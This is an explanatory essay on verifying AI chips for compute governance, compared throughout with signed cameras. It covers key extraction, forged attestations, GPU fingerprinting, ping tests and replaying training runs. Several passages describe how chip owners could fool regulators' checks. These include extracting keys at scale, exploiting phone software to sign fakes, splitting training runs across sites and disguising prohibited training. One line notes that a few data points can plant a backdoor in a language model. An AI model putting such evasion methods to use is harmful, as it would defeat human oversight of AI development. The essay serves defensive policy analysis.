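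Some blockchain networks' responses to TEE.fail show how much the threat model matters. According to Chuang and colleagues, several are adding checks that a processor is in a secure cloud building, or accepting only listed processors known to be in safe places. Intel has published a method for a data centre's operator to sign a statement that a particular processor is in its custody. These measures make sense if the operator is trustworthy, but they are close to circular for a regulator, who cannot assume that. A location check relies on the key in the chip, and the key is reliable only if the chip is already in a building where nobody will tamper with it. A custody statement relies on the word of the operator, who is the party under suspicion.

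### What it costs to extract many keys

Most physical attacks have a fixed cost, for research and equipment, and a further cost for each device. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost per device and n the number of devices, then

total cost = F + c × n

A forger needs the key from only one camera, so n is 1. That key can sign any number of fake photographs until somebody notices and withdraws trust from it. If the whole job cost $100,000 and the forger signed 10,000 pictures, each would cost $10.

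A smuggler who wants to move 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys if each chip has its own key and the regulator expects a separate answer from each chip. The figures in this table are hypothetical. They assume a chip sells for $30,000, developing the attack costs $1 million, and extracting each key costs another $1,000 in labour and materials.

| Chips diverted | Attack cost per chip | Share of the $30,000 price |
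|---|---|---|
| 100 | $11,000 | 37% |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | $1,100 | 3.7% |
| 100,000 | $1,010 | 3.4% |

The development cost would probably discourage a small smuggler. For a large one, that cost would be close to zero per chip, leaving a surcharge of about 3%. Smugglers already move AI chips on a large scale. If a barred buyer would pay 50% above the normal price, extraction would have to cost around $15,000 per chip to wipe out the profit margin. Separate keys alone may therefore not deter anyone who can spread the development cost over a big shipment.

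The $1,000 in this example is an assumption and is not based on the price of the TEE.fail equipment. That equipment is reusable, so its price would belong in the fixed cost. No one has published a figure for the cost of extracting keys from thousands of AI chips.

Ansari, who is more optimistic, accepts that a state with specialised laboratories could open a chip and probe or alter its circuits, but considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one by one. That seems right for attacks on the silicon. However, the TEE.fail researchers used second-hand equipment and did not open the processor. An attacker will use the cheapest method that works, so a regulator can't rely on the high cost of opening chips to keep the keys safe.

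A class break, in which one discovery defeats every chip of a type, would reduce the smuggler's costs far more than cheaper equipment would. The smuggler would pay little beyond the fixed cost, because c would fall to almost nothing. Ansari considers the most serious threat from states to be a class break caused by a backdoor, which someone inserts during design, manufacture or packaging and which then appears in a whole production run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests using a variety of chip designs, so that a single flaw affects only some of them. The designs would have to differ in substance, not only in their keys. Canon used different keys for different models, but ElcomSoft still extracted the keys for ten models.

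### Sealed enclosures

One way to raise the cost per chip is to make the hardware react when someone opens it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* defines four strengths of protection. Tamper-resistant hardware costs more to attack than some attackers can afford. Tamper-evident hardware doesn't stop an attack, but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. Tamper-responding hardware, such as flexHEG's enclosure, detects an attack and acts. "Tamper-proof" means that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat the protection.

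Manufacturers have used tamper-responding enclosures on a smaller scale for decades to protect cryptographic coprocessors, and the American FIPS 140 certification process tests their physical defences, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). A fine mesh of wires around the device can detect a break, or a transmitter inside can send out radio waves and detect changes in their reflections. Both methods need power, which is hard to supply to a chip in a shipping crate. Another approach generates the key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure each time the device starts. Opening the enclosure changes these irregularities, so the device can no longer produce the key, even if the power was off at the time.

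An AI chip is much harder to enclose than a coprocessor. It draws hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let the heat out without leaving a gap in the protection. A sealed enclosure also prevents technicians from replacing faulty parts. Finally, the enclosure has to cover enough of the machine. The TEE.fail attack targeted the connection between the processor and its memory, so sealing the processor alone would not have stopped it. FlexHEG would put the AI chip's memory inside the enclosure for this sort of reason.

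False alarms become a problem in large clusters. Suppose an enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years on average. A data centre with 10,000 enclosures would then have about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week. Each could interrupt a training run, and if each also destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $3 million of hardware a year without having done anything wrong.

The same destructive response would hurt a smuggler. If half of all attempts ruined the chip, each successful extraction would, on average, destroy one other chip, and the surcharge would rise from about 3% to more than 100%. Deleting the key would be a milder penalty. Unless the chip also needed a licence to run, the smuggler could still use it for computation, though it would no longer respond to the regulator.

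Nobody has shown that an enclosure for AI hardware can achieve a failure rate like that against a capable attacker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things researchers still have to design and manufacture.

### Inspecting the seals

Tamper-evident hardware is easier to engineer, because it only has to show an inspector that someone has interfered with it. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for agreements between states and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. A government that attacked its own chips would risk leaving evidence.

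Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips at a site have broken seals and an inspector examines s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1% of the chips had been tampered with, checking a sample of 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of chips at the site hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The calculation assumes that an inspector always recognises a broken seal and that the owner can't choose which chips to show.

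A more basic limit of inspection is that the inspector can only examine chips that are present. If an owner extracts the keys and ships the chips abroad, the evidence of tampering leaves with the chips. The inspector may still notice that chips are missing, but only by counting the hardware as well as checking for responses from the right keys. Inspections also take a lot of labour, leave chips unchecked between visits, and deter only owners who mind getting caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* draws on earlier work to distinguish attackers who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden from attackers who don't care about discovery. A seal may deter a cloud company that wants to keep its export licence, but not a smuggling ring that has already sold the chips.

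### Identifying a chip without a stored key

Tee and Happel propose doing without the key. Manufacturing leaves small differences in the hardware that make each chip unique, and a suitable program can measure them. This hardware fingerprint could identify a chip without a stored secret that its owner could copy.

Their program makes parts of the GPU race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. This order varies from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the conditions of the race, so each seed gives a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before sale, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the results. Later, a landmark server would send the chip one of those seeds that it had not used before, so the owner could not pass by replaying earlier answers. The server would compare the chip's answer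 with the stored one and time the reply.

The two researchers presented a test of this at a 2026 workshop of the ICML machine learning conference. They rented 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs and used two seeds, with ten runs per seed. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

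This is a promising result for such a small test, but a regulator would have to check hundreds of thousands of chips. An error rate of 1.2% would mean about 1,200 wrong matches for every 100,000 chips checked, and the rate could well be higher because more chips would have similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel say that more runs per chip would probably be necessary. They have not yet established whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes in temperature. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, registering enough seeds for weekly checks over five years would take about 1 hour 40 minutes per chip before sale, and registering enough for daily checks would take almost 12 hours.

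Timing looks like the hardest problem. The fingerprint program runs for about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who found a way to run it just 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds. At 150 km per millisecond, that is more than 4,000 km, about twice the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Tee and Happel recognise that faster or irregular running times are a danger, but their experiment tested identification, not location. They also acknowledge that the method fails if someone can simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers. The fingerprint removes the need for a secret that an owner might extract, but an owner might be able to imitate the chip's behaviour instead, and other researchers have yet to try this.

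### How far the camera experience applies

Almost the same mistakes Canon made are possible with chips. A secret shared by many devices is only as safe as the least protected of them, and a separate secret for each device is little better if the verifier doesn't check which device it belongs to. The second mistake is easy to repeat. Chuang and colleagues could use one extracted Intel key to vouch for other machines, much as Sklyarov could use one camera's secret to sign for any other. If a regulator accepted reports without checking which device each key belonged to, a smuggler could extract one key and make unlimited false reports, as a forger could with photos. To make the smuggler extract a key for every chip, the regulator would have to register every key, expect a response from each one, and tie the GPU's report to the processor beside it.

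Imperfect protection is otherwise more useful for chips than for cameras. A forger needs only one broken camera, so a camera's protection has to hold on every unit sold. With chips, protection that only slows key extraction or ruins some of the hardware still reduces the number that a smuggler can profitably move. That benefit depends on the rule being enforced. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that if the rule limited the size of a cluster, for instance, a few compromised chips could be enough to link clusters that were supposed to stay separate.

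Chip owners can also spend far more than a photographer on extracting a key. A shipment of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each is worth $300 million, enough to justify a well-equipped laboratory, and a government might not need to make a profit. For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues therefore treat the chip's security features as one of six sources of evidence. The others are devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that owners could get around the technical sources until research has advanced substantially, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology.

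## Can a genuine device be made to vouch for something false?

Someone who can't extract a device's key may still be able to get the device to sign a false record. To prevent this, Sklyarov advised Canon to block outside software as well as hide the key. Since 2025, the problem has affected a Nikon camera and Google's Pixel phones, even though the keys were not extracted in either case.

### Nikon's multiple exposures

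On 4 September 2025, eight days after releasing its signing firmware for the Z6III, Nikon confirmed a fault that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. The fault involved multiple exposure, a feature that combines several pictures into one. Horshack used the fault to get the Z6III to sign a picture taken by another camera that had no certificate. Weeks later he got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone*. The signed picture was a direct digital copy of the AI image, so it had none of the flaws that photographing a screen might leave. As heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out, Horshack bypassed the camera's cryptography without having to crack it.

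The multiple-exposure function accepted a stored picture without checking that the same camera had taken it, and the signing function then certified the combined image as the camera's own. Testing either function alone would probably not have revealed this design error, because each worked as intended.

The camera could accurately describe a multiple exposure that includes a stored picture by listing the stored picture as a parent, as C2PA editing programs do. It could instead combine only pictures that carry its own valid signature, or stop signing whenever multiple exposure is on. Nikon suspended the service and withdrew the certificates it had issued.

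### A Pixel phone with compromised software

Horshack used the camera's software as Nikon had shipped it. A phone's owner may also be able to take control of its software, which Google's certificate checks are supposed to catch. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) reported in August that these checks can miss it, and that a compromised Android phone could sign any image its owner chose as a camera original. Buchanan, a security researcher, published an AI-generated image that C2PA verification accepted as an unedited photograph from the Pixel's camera app. YouTube also labelled one of Buchanan's signed videos as captured with a camera. The label disappeared the same day, and Buchanan presumes that Google removed it by hand.

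Buchanan chose the Pixel because its camera app holds C2PA's highest assurance level. The phone's security chip protected the key, even from someone with full control of the operating system. But that person could pose as the camera app and have the chip sign whatever they liked.

The phone's attestation did not expose the intrusion because everything in it was true. According to Buchanan, the attestation covers whether the phone's startup program is locked, whether the keys that check the operating system are the maker's own, and which security update is running. Google refuses the certificate if the owner unlocks the startup program, as the usual way of installing a modified operating system requires. But exploiting a flaw in the genuine system changes none of these facts, so Google still issues the certificate.

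The usual defence is to fix known flaws and refuse certificates to phones without the latest update. Buchanan replies that working exploits for fully updated Pixels were already public, and that governments and phone-forensics companies keep others private. Physical attacks, which Buchanan used at first, can work even on fully updated phones. Buchanan concludes that C2PA on Android is broken in a way "that cannot be realistically patched".

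That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Buchanan also reports that the physical attack stopped working on one Samsung phone after an update switched on an extra protection. It is harder to dispute that, at any given time, somebody can break into a fully updated phone. About six weeks after Buchanan's report, hackers earned $560,000 for Pixel 10 exploits at the Pwn2Own Ireland contest (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). The prizes were not for forging photographs, but a forger could start from the same kind of break-in.

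### Everything between the sensor and the key

Engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that has to work correctly for a security claim to hold. In a signing camera, it includes every component that could change or replace the picture before the device signs it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *ProvCam*, compared three places where a phone could sign a video, on the assumption that the phone's owner is the forger:

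| Where the phone signs | What the forger has to defeat |
|---|---|
| In an ordinary app | Any one of the operating system, the processor's protected software, the wiring or the sensor |
| In a protected area of the main processor | Any one of the protected software, the wiring or the sensor |
| Inside the camera module | The module's sealed package |

The amount of trusted software also differs. Liu and colleagues estimate about 680,000 lines of code for a version in the processor's protected area and at most 68,000 for their own module. To see why a tenfold reduction matters, suppose that exploitable flaws occur independently, at an average of one per 100,000 lines. The chance that N lines contain no flaw is then about

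e^(−N / 100,000)

This gives 0.1% for the larger version and about 51% for the smaller one. The flaw rate is invented, and real flaws tend to cluster, but the calculation shows how quickly the odds worsen as software grows, and that even a small design can easily contain a flaw.

Counting lines of code understates the risk from extra features, because features can interact. A camera with 30 features has 435 pairs, and adding one more feature creates 30 new pairs. Nikon's fault came from the interaction between multiple exposure and signing. A maker that wants reliable signatures therefore has to check each new creative feature against the signing function, even when the feature has nothing to do with security.

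### Signing inside the camera module

Liu and colleagues built a prototype of the smallest arrangement in their comparison, a module called ProvCam that captures, processes, compresses and signs the video before the rest of the phone can interfere. When a trusted recording starts, the module resets itself and then accepts only one command from the phone's processor, the one that ends the recording. A small controller inside the module runs the camera from a fixed list of commands the manufacturer recorded in advance.

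Uncompressed video takes up a lot of memory, and building that much into the module would be expensive. ProvCam instead stores the frames in the phone's ordinary memory, where an attacker might alter them. The module hashes each frame on the way out and again on the way back, and signs the video only if the two hashes match. Storing the frames outside the module reduced the extra circuitry from about 182 million transistors to 54 million, or roughly 0.3% of the number in a modern phone's main chip.

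The prototype recorded 720p video at 60 frames per second with almost no loss of speed. The researchers estimate that it added 0.6 watts to the 5.3 watts that the ordinary video pipeline used. They built it on a reprogrammable development board, so the sealed package meant to keep the owner out is still only a proposal. They argue that the design would defeat seven kinds of attack, assuming that nobody can get inside the package and that the manufacturer is honest.

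Even this small design had a gap at first. If a recording stopped partway through a frame, the module could sign part of a frame that it had not finished checking. Liu and colleagues noticed this and changed the design to discard incomplete frames.

ProvCam stays small partly because its trusted mode offers only one fixed combination of settings. For any other settings, the owner switches to a normal mode, which has every feature but produces no signature. With this design, a Nikon owner could not have used multiple exposure in the trusted mode.

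### Signing in the sensor itself

Researchers at ETH Zurich have moved the signing step earlier, into the sensor chip. According to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos*, the chip signs images, video or sound at the moment of capture, and the signature can go into a public register for later comparison. Fernando Cardes, who co-developed the chip, says a forger would have to attack it physically, which would make mass forgery practically impossible. Felix Franke, another developer, says it barely matters whether the people and equipment that handle the data afterwards are trustworthy.

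The public evidence for this is weaker than for ProvCam, because PetaPixel reports the developers' claims without measurements of speed or power. Cost is also an obstacle, because this method needs a redesigned sensor, whereas makers can add C2PA to many existing cameras with a firmware update. The developers are looking for ways to reduce the cost.

Franke's claim also needs a qualification because, as Apple points out in its paper on Reference mode, raw sensor values aren't a viewable image until software has filled in colours and corrected for the lens. A signature on the raw values proves nothing about the finished picture unless the viewer can also trust that processing. Apple does the processing on its own servers, so the trusted computing base includes those servers instead of the phone's operating system.

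Reference mode is the best evidence that signing at the sensor is practical, because Apple already sells it. The sensor starts up in a mode that signs pixels immediately after capture and prevents its firmware from altering them. Apple says this protects against a compromised operating system and against false data inserted between the sensor and the processor. Apple's servers add a check that doesn't depend on the signature. *Apple Reference Image* (Rechsteiner, 2026, in German) describes this check as a neural network that scores whether the data have the physical properties of real sensor readings.

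Before the feature's release, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control of both hardware and software would leave photographing a screen as the easiest attack. Developers raised the same objection after the launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

### What a chip's measurement leaves out

An AI server's attestation is more like the Pixel's than like a signature made at the sensor. If the owner exploits a flaw in the software while it is running, the measurement taken when it loaded will still be correct. Daily reports help only if the server measures its running state again for each one.

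A program may also run instructions that the measurement didn't cover. Much AI software consists of scripts that a general-purpose program runs. If the server measures only that program, its report will be the same whatever script the developer supplies. Either the measurement has to include the scripts, or the measured program has to reject any script the verifier hasn't approved.

The closest parallel to Nikon's fault probably involves saved models. Developers routinely save a partly trained model and continue training it later, sometimes on different machines. If a regulator wants to know how much computation went into a model, but the chips count only their own work, they could sign an accurate count that leaves out most of the training because it happened elsewhere. As with an edited photograph, the record would have to identify the saved model the developer started from and include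 the signed history of its earlier training.

The verifier also has to know which machine a statement describes, since the TEE.fail researchers could pass off another computer's GPU report as their own. Apple guards against this by linking the sensor's key to the secure enclave's key during manufacture. Server makers could similarly register processors and GPUs together, but they would have to update the register regularly because data centres replace faulty parts much more often than phone owners replace camera sensors.

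Ping tests avoid most of these problems because no long chain of software prepares the data for signing. A report on a workload depends on much more, including the processor, the GPU's firmware, the AI software and the connections between machines.

### A guarantee processor compared with a camera

The guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal has a big advantage over a camera because nobody buys it for its features. It needs no creative modes or downloadable apps, and its designers can refuse any addition that would make it harder to check. They can also leave out the mechanisms that keep newer phones' signatures anonymous.

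The chip designer's task is also harder because the guarantee processor would have to handle everything its customers run, including kinds of AI training that don't exist yet. ProvCam can limit its trusted mode to one combination of settings because, as its designers observe, not every video has to be verifiable. If an AI chip had an unsigned mode, an owner with something to hide would use it. The guarantee processor would also have to keep up with much faster data transfer. ProvCam hashes raw video at about 83 megabytes per second, while a leading AI chip can exchange data with neighbouring chips thousands of times faster.

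A camera's signature has to exclude false material, but it doesn't have to cover everything the camera saw. A report on a chip's work has to be both accurate and complete. If a developer is allowed only a limited amount of computation, a report that omits half of what the developer used is false even if every operation listed took place.

The guarantee processor could also acquire extra features, because each job that Petrie and colleagues suggest for it, from ping tests to firmware updates, adds code that runs alongside the rest. Some of these jobs could run on separate circuits. Petrie's licensing block needs less than a thousandth of the transistors that ProvCam adds to a phone, and a circuit that only answers ping tests could also be simple. If that circuit had its own key, a flaw in the much larger program that monitors workloads would not also let the owner forge the chip's location.

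## What corresponds in AI chips to photographing a screen?

A camera with a well-protected key and faultless software will still sign a photograph of a television showing a bridge collapse that never happened. Researchers use the term "recapture" for photographing a screen or a print so that a genuine camera signs the copy. The underlying weakness has an older name, the analog hole.

The name "analog hole" comes from copy protection. Film and music companies encrypted discs and broadcasts so that only approved players could decode them. But the player still had to turn the data into light and sound, and anyone with a camcorder or a microphone could record those and keep an unprotected copy. Trusted cameras have the same hole in reverse, because a forger can use it to get a false scene into a protected system rather than a genuine film out of one.

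### Can people or software spot a recapture?

*Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that forgers cannot hack the camera itself and tests how convincing recaptures are. Liu also led the earlier work on ProvCam. The researchers photographed pictures displayed on large, high-quality televisions, leaving the edges of the television out of the frame. They then showed 43 students eight originals and eight recaptures in random order. The students knew that some of the pictures were recaptures, but they classified only 50.15% correctly (95% confidence interval 45.88% to 54.42%), about the same as random guessing.

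The students recognised about 44% of the recaptures and, it seems, 56% of the originals. The paper labels the second figure the false-alarm rate, but that would not fit the overall score. The study was small, and everyone looked at the pictures on a 14-inch laptop. An experienced picture editor with a larger screen might do better, but nobody would have warned the editor that half of the pictures were recaptures.

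The paper also presents a detection system, called Scoop, that relies on depth. Some phones have a time-of-flight sensor, which sends out light and uses its return to work out how far away each part of the scene is. A television is flat, so the sensor measures a flat surface even when the screen shows a long street. That alone proves little, because walls and floors are flat too. Liu and colleagues therefore added an AI model that estimates depth from the ordinary colour picture. In a recapture, this model mistakes the picture on the screen for a real scene, as people do. If the model estimates the depth of a street where the sensor measured a flat surface, Scoop highlights the area in red. With a bare wall, both the model and the sensor give a flat result, so there is no alarm.

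In practice the comparison is messier because phone depth sensors have low resolution and the model often gets absolute distances wrong. Scoop divides the measured scene into continuous surfaces and compares each one with the same area of the estimated scene. It accepts the area if a single surface fills all or most of it in the estimated scene. Otherwise, it tries to align the two shapes and flags the area if they still don't match.

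The researchers recorded each of 122 test scenes with two phones. Of these scenes, 78 were recaptures, made with televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard figures. Scoop detected 94.81% of the recaptures on an iPhone 14 Pro. On a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, which has a noisier type of depth sensor, it detected 74.03% and wrongly flagged 17.78% of the harmless scenes. The paper gives the iPhone's false-alarm rate as 0.02%, but with only 44 harmless scenes, a single error would be about 2%. The figure is probably a proportion, 0.02, with a percent sign added by mistake. When the researchers reduced the iPhone's depth resolution to roughly the Samsung's, its false-alarm rate also rose to 17.78%.

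Even a 2% false-positive rate would be a nuisance in a newsroom. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 signed photographs, ten of which are recaptures. At the iPhone's rates, Scoop would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 200 genuine photographs, so only about one in twenty flagged photographs would be a recapture. Liu and colleagues intend Scoop to show viewers where to look and let them decide. They also note that a recapture can mislead people unintentionally, as when someone photographs a large screen showing an important event and viewers assume the photographer was there.

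Scoop does not cover several kinds of false scene. If the forged subject is itself flat, such as an altered contract, the sensor and the model give matching results and Scoop does not detect the forgery. The phones' depth sensors reach only about 8 metres, although a screen large enough to fool a viewer from further away would be expensive. The researchers did not test curved displays. They accept that a specially made three-dimensional object could defeat the method, and that a real place with actors certainly would. Earlier detectors look for the faint patterns that a screen leaves in a photograph, but they need training on each type of display and do not work against prints.

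Sony already sells a depth check for its cameras. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the camera captures the picture and depth information on one sensor, along a single light axis. This should avoid the poor alignment between depth sensor and main camera that Scoop had on the Samsung phone. PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* reported that Sony had extended the system to video. The PXW-Z300 camcorder, however, signs video but does not support the depth check.

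Sony claims that depth information lets a verifier confirm "with a high degree of accuracy" that a photo's subject was real, but it gives no error rates. Outsiders would struggle to measure them, because the check runs on Sony's own validation site and only paying subscribers can use it. The iPhone results make the claim plausible, but they come from a different kind of sensor and can't replace a test of Sony's sensor.

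### True reports that mislead

The closest equivalent to a recapture is a report that correctly describes an AI chip's work but leads the regulator to a wrong conclusion about that work. The comparison is inexact because a chip has no lens and receives its inputs as numbers.

Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, where the centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs if they run for longer and in a different configuration. A regulator with an accurate report of how many chips ran, and for how long, still could not tell which kind of model was trained.

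A rule therefore has to refer to something a verifier can measure, such as the number of operations, the type of training data or the model's score on a test. Baker and colleagues stress that verifying compliance with such a rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. A regulator who proved that a developer stayed below a limit on operations would still need a separate analysis to find out whether models below that limit are safe.

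A developer could widen the gap by disguising its work. Baker and colleagues warn that it could prepare code or data so that one kind of work passes for another. They suggest checking whether the data have the statistical patterns of ordinary text and whether the training code has the usual structure. Implausible claims would also attract suspicion, such as a major AI company saying it had spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Power measurements might distinguish developing a model from running a finished one, but they are too coarse to identify a prohibited type of training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect classification by power use to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to evade it.

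Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer could also split a large training run among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Each site's report could be accurate and look harmless. One remedy they find promising is to limit the connections out of each group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. That link could carry the text a finished model produces, but it would be too slow for the data that groups of chips must exchange to train a model together.

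Dividing a run in time raises the saved-model problem again, because a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers generated by a known method, so that a partly trained model could not pass as a new one. Rules like these let a regulator forbid arrangements that would be too hard to interpret, whereas a picture editor cannot set rules for what happens in front of a lens.

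### Repeating part of the computation

Nobody can go back and photograph the bridge again at the same moment. A computation starts from digital data that its owner can store, so a verifier with the same data and program can repeat any part of it. Training consists of a long series of steps. If S_i is the complete state of the training after step i, and x_i is the batch of data for that step, then

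S_i = T(S_{i−1}, x_i)

where T is the training procedure. A verifier who has the earlier state and the data can compute the later state and compare it with the developer's record.

Shavit built a monitoring scheme around this. At random moments, the chip's firmware takes a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Meanwhile the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way, called checkpoints. An inspector later reads a hash from a chip and asks for the transcript of the run that produced it. The verifier does not have to repeat the whole run. Following an earlier method called Proof-of-Learning, the verifier selects some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and accepts the result if

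‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the developer's later checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's version of it, and ε is a small allowance for differences between machines.

The hash from the chip matters because a transcript alone could describe a different, harmless run. A developer might still try to invent a transcript that leads to the right hash. To make this harder, Shavit suggests that the developer commit to the data and settings before training starts, by having the chip record a hash of them. At that point nobody knows what the model will look like when the firmware takes its snapshot. It is less clear how to do this for reinforcement learning, because much of the training data may not exist until training is under way.

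*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added further checks. One tests a checkpoint for traces of its most recent training data, because a model temporarily fits data it has just trained on unusually well. In the paper's experiments, the checks caught every attack known from Proof-of-Learning research. Baker and colleagues caution that these checks are rules of thumb, which a new kind of attack might get past.

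The developer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will repeat. In *SciCheck* (2026), the verifier chooses them with a random value that doesn't exist until the developer has committed to the record, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. Ping tests use new random numbers for the same reason.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, studied a customer who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model, which means adapting an existing model with some further training. If a run has N steps, k of them are false, and the auditor checks s steps at random, the chance of selecting at least one false step is

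1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and ten checks, the auditor would find a single false step only 5% of the time, and would find at least one of ten false steps about 41% of the time. For a 90% chance of finding a single false step, the auditor would have to check 180 of the 200. Random checks are therefore good at exposing a provider who faked much of the run and poor at exposing one small change.

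Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating checks on steps where the provider's own records showed an unusual jump. They set the number of checks needed to catch particular kinds of cheating and timed the audits. When the provider had altered the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, the audit took 49% less time than purely random checks in one case and 67% less in another. When the provider had skipped steps without leaving an unusual jump, it took 38% longer. They point out that sealing a record prevents later changes but does not make it truthful, and a camera's signature has the same limitation. However, the auditor, unlike the editor, can test whether the sealed record is true.

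A successful check tells the verifier which data and settings produced the model. The verifier can then test the model itself, for example to see whether it can write software that breaks into computers. A picture editor can't do anything comparable with the bridge. But if a provider openly commits to harmful training data, the repeated steps will match perfectly, a case Xia and colleagues exclude. The verifier still has to recognise the data as harmful, and even then may not know what the developer wants the model for.

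### Noise, secrecy and cost

Two honest runs of the same training usually produce slightly different models. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into thousands of parts, and different types of chip combine the parts in different orders. Verifiers therefore need the allowance ε, which can also hide some cheating.

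How much that room matters depends on what the verifier is looking for. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They eliminated the allowance by training a language model with software that performs every operation in a fixed order. Anyone can repeat any step of that training on ordinary hardware, including a different type of chip, and get the same result down to the last bit.

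The method made training about five times slower than well-optimised standard software on the same 48 H100 chips. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and this one is about 400%. Donaghy and colleagues see room for improvement. A verifier with the same type of machine as the developer may also be able to avoid much of the slowdown, since standard software often has a setting that makes results repeatable on one type of machine. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

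Secrecy may be harder to handle than noise. Donaghy and colleagues published all of their model's training data and its checkpoints, and the auditor in ReplayAudit can inspect the customer's data. A leading AI company would probably refuse to show such material to a regulator, let alone to a rival government. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript and later load the files themselves into the cluster. The cluster would check the files against the hashes, repeat the selected segments and report whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers of this kind "a tall order".

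The developer also has to store the checkpoints, which can take up terabytes each, until an inspector asks for them. Somebody then has to visit the chips to read the hashes. Shavit estimated in 2023 that reliably catching training runs of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

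Repeating declared work reveals nothing about work that the developer did not declare. To address this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all the data entering or leaving a data centre. The developer keeps the data and must produce any part that the verifier asks for, so that a separate, secure facility can check it against the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random requests would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one of them. The device is meant to prevent the results of a secret computation from leaving unnoticed through the monitored cables, but it doesn't stop the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to determine whether the declared work was permitted.

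### A chip's location

A verifier can measure a chip's location again today, but that won't establish where the chip was last Tuesday, because the owner may have moved it since. In this way, a claim about location is more like a photograph than a claim about computation. Satellite navigation is unsuitable for locating chips in data centres, and partly for the same reasons, Liu and colleagues doubt that it can expose many recaptures.

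A ping test is harder to fool. It works much like the iPhone's depth sensor, timing a signal's round trip, but over thousands of kilometres instead of a few metres. A forger can put a convincing model in front of the depth sensor, which will then measure the model accurately. But as long as the key is still inside the chip, a forger can't make a distant chip appear close, because no signal can travel faster than light.

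### Cameras in data centres

Some plans for verifying AI agreements rely on actual cameras, so the analog hole applies to them literally. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, five included tamper-proof cameras, and three included rerunning declared workloads.

Cameras could monitor chips between inspections, and the nuclear precedent is encouraging. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its inspections. In one approach Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure the declared chips stay there. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and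 Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests also filming chips in storage and in transit to catch anyone who tampers with them.

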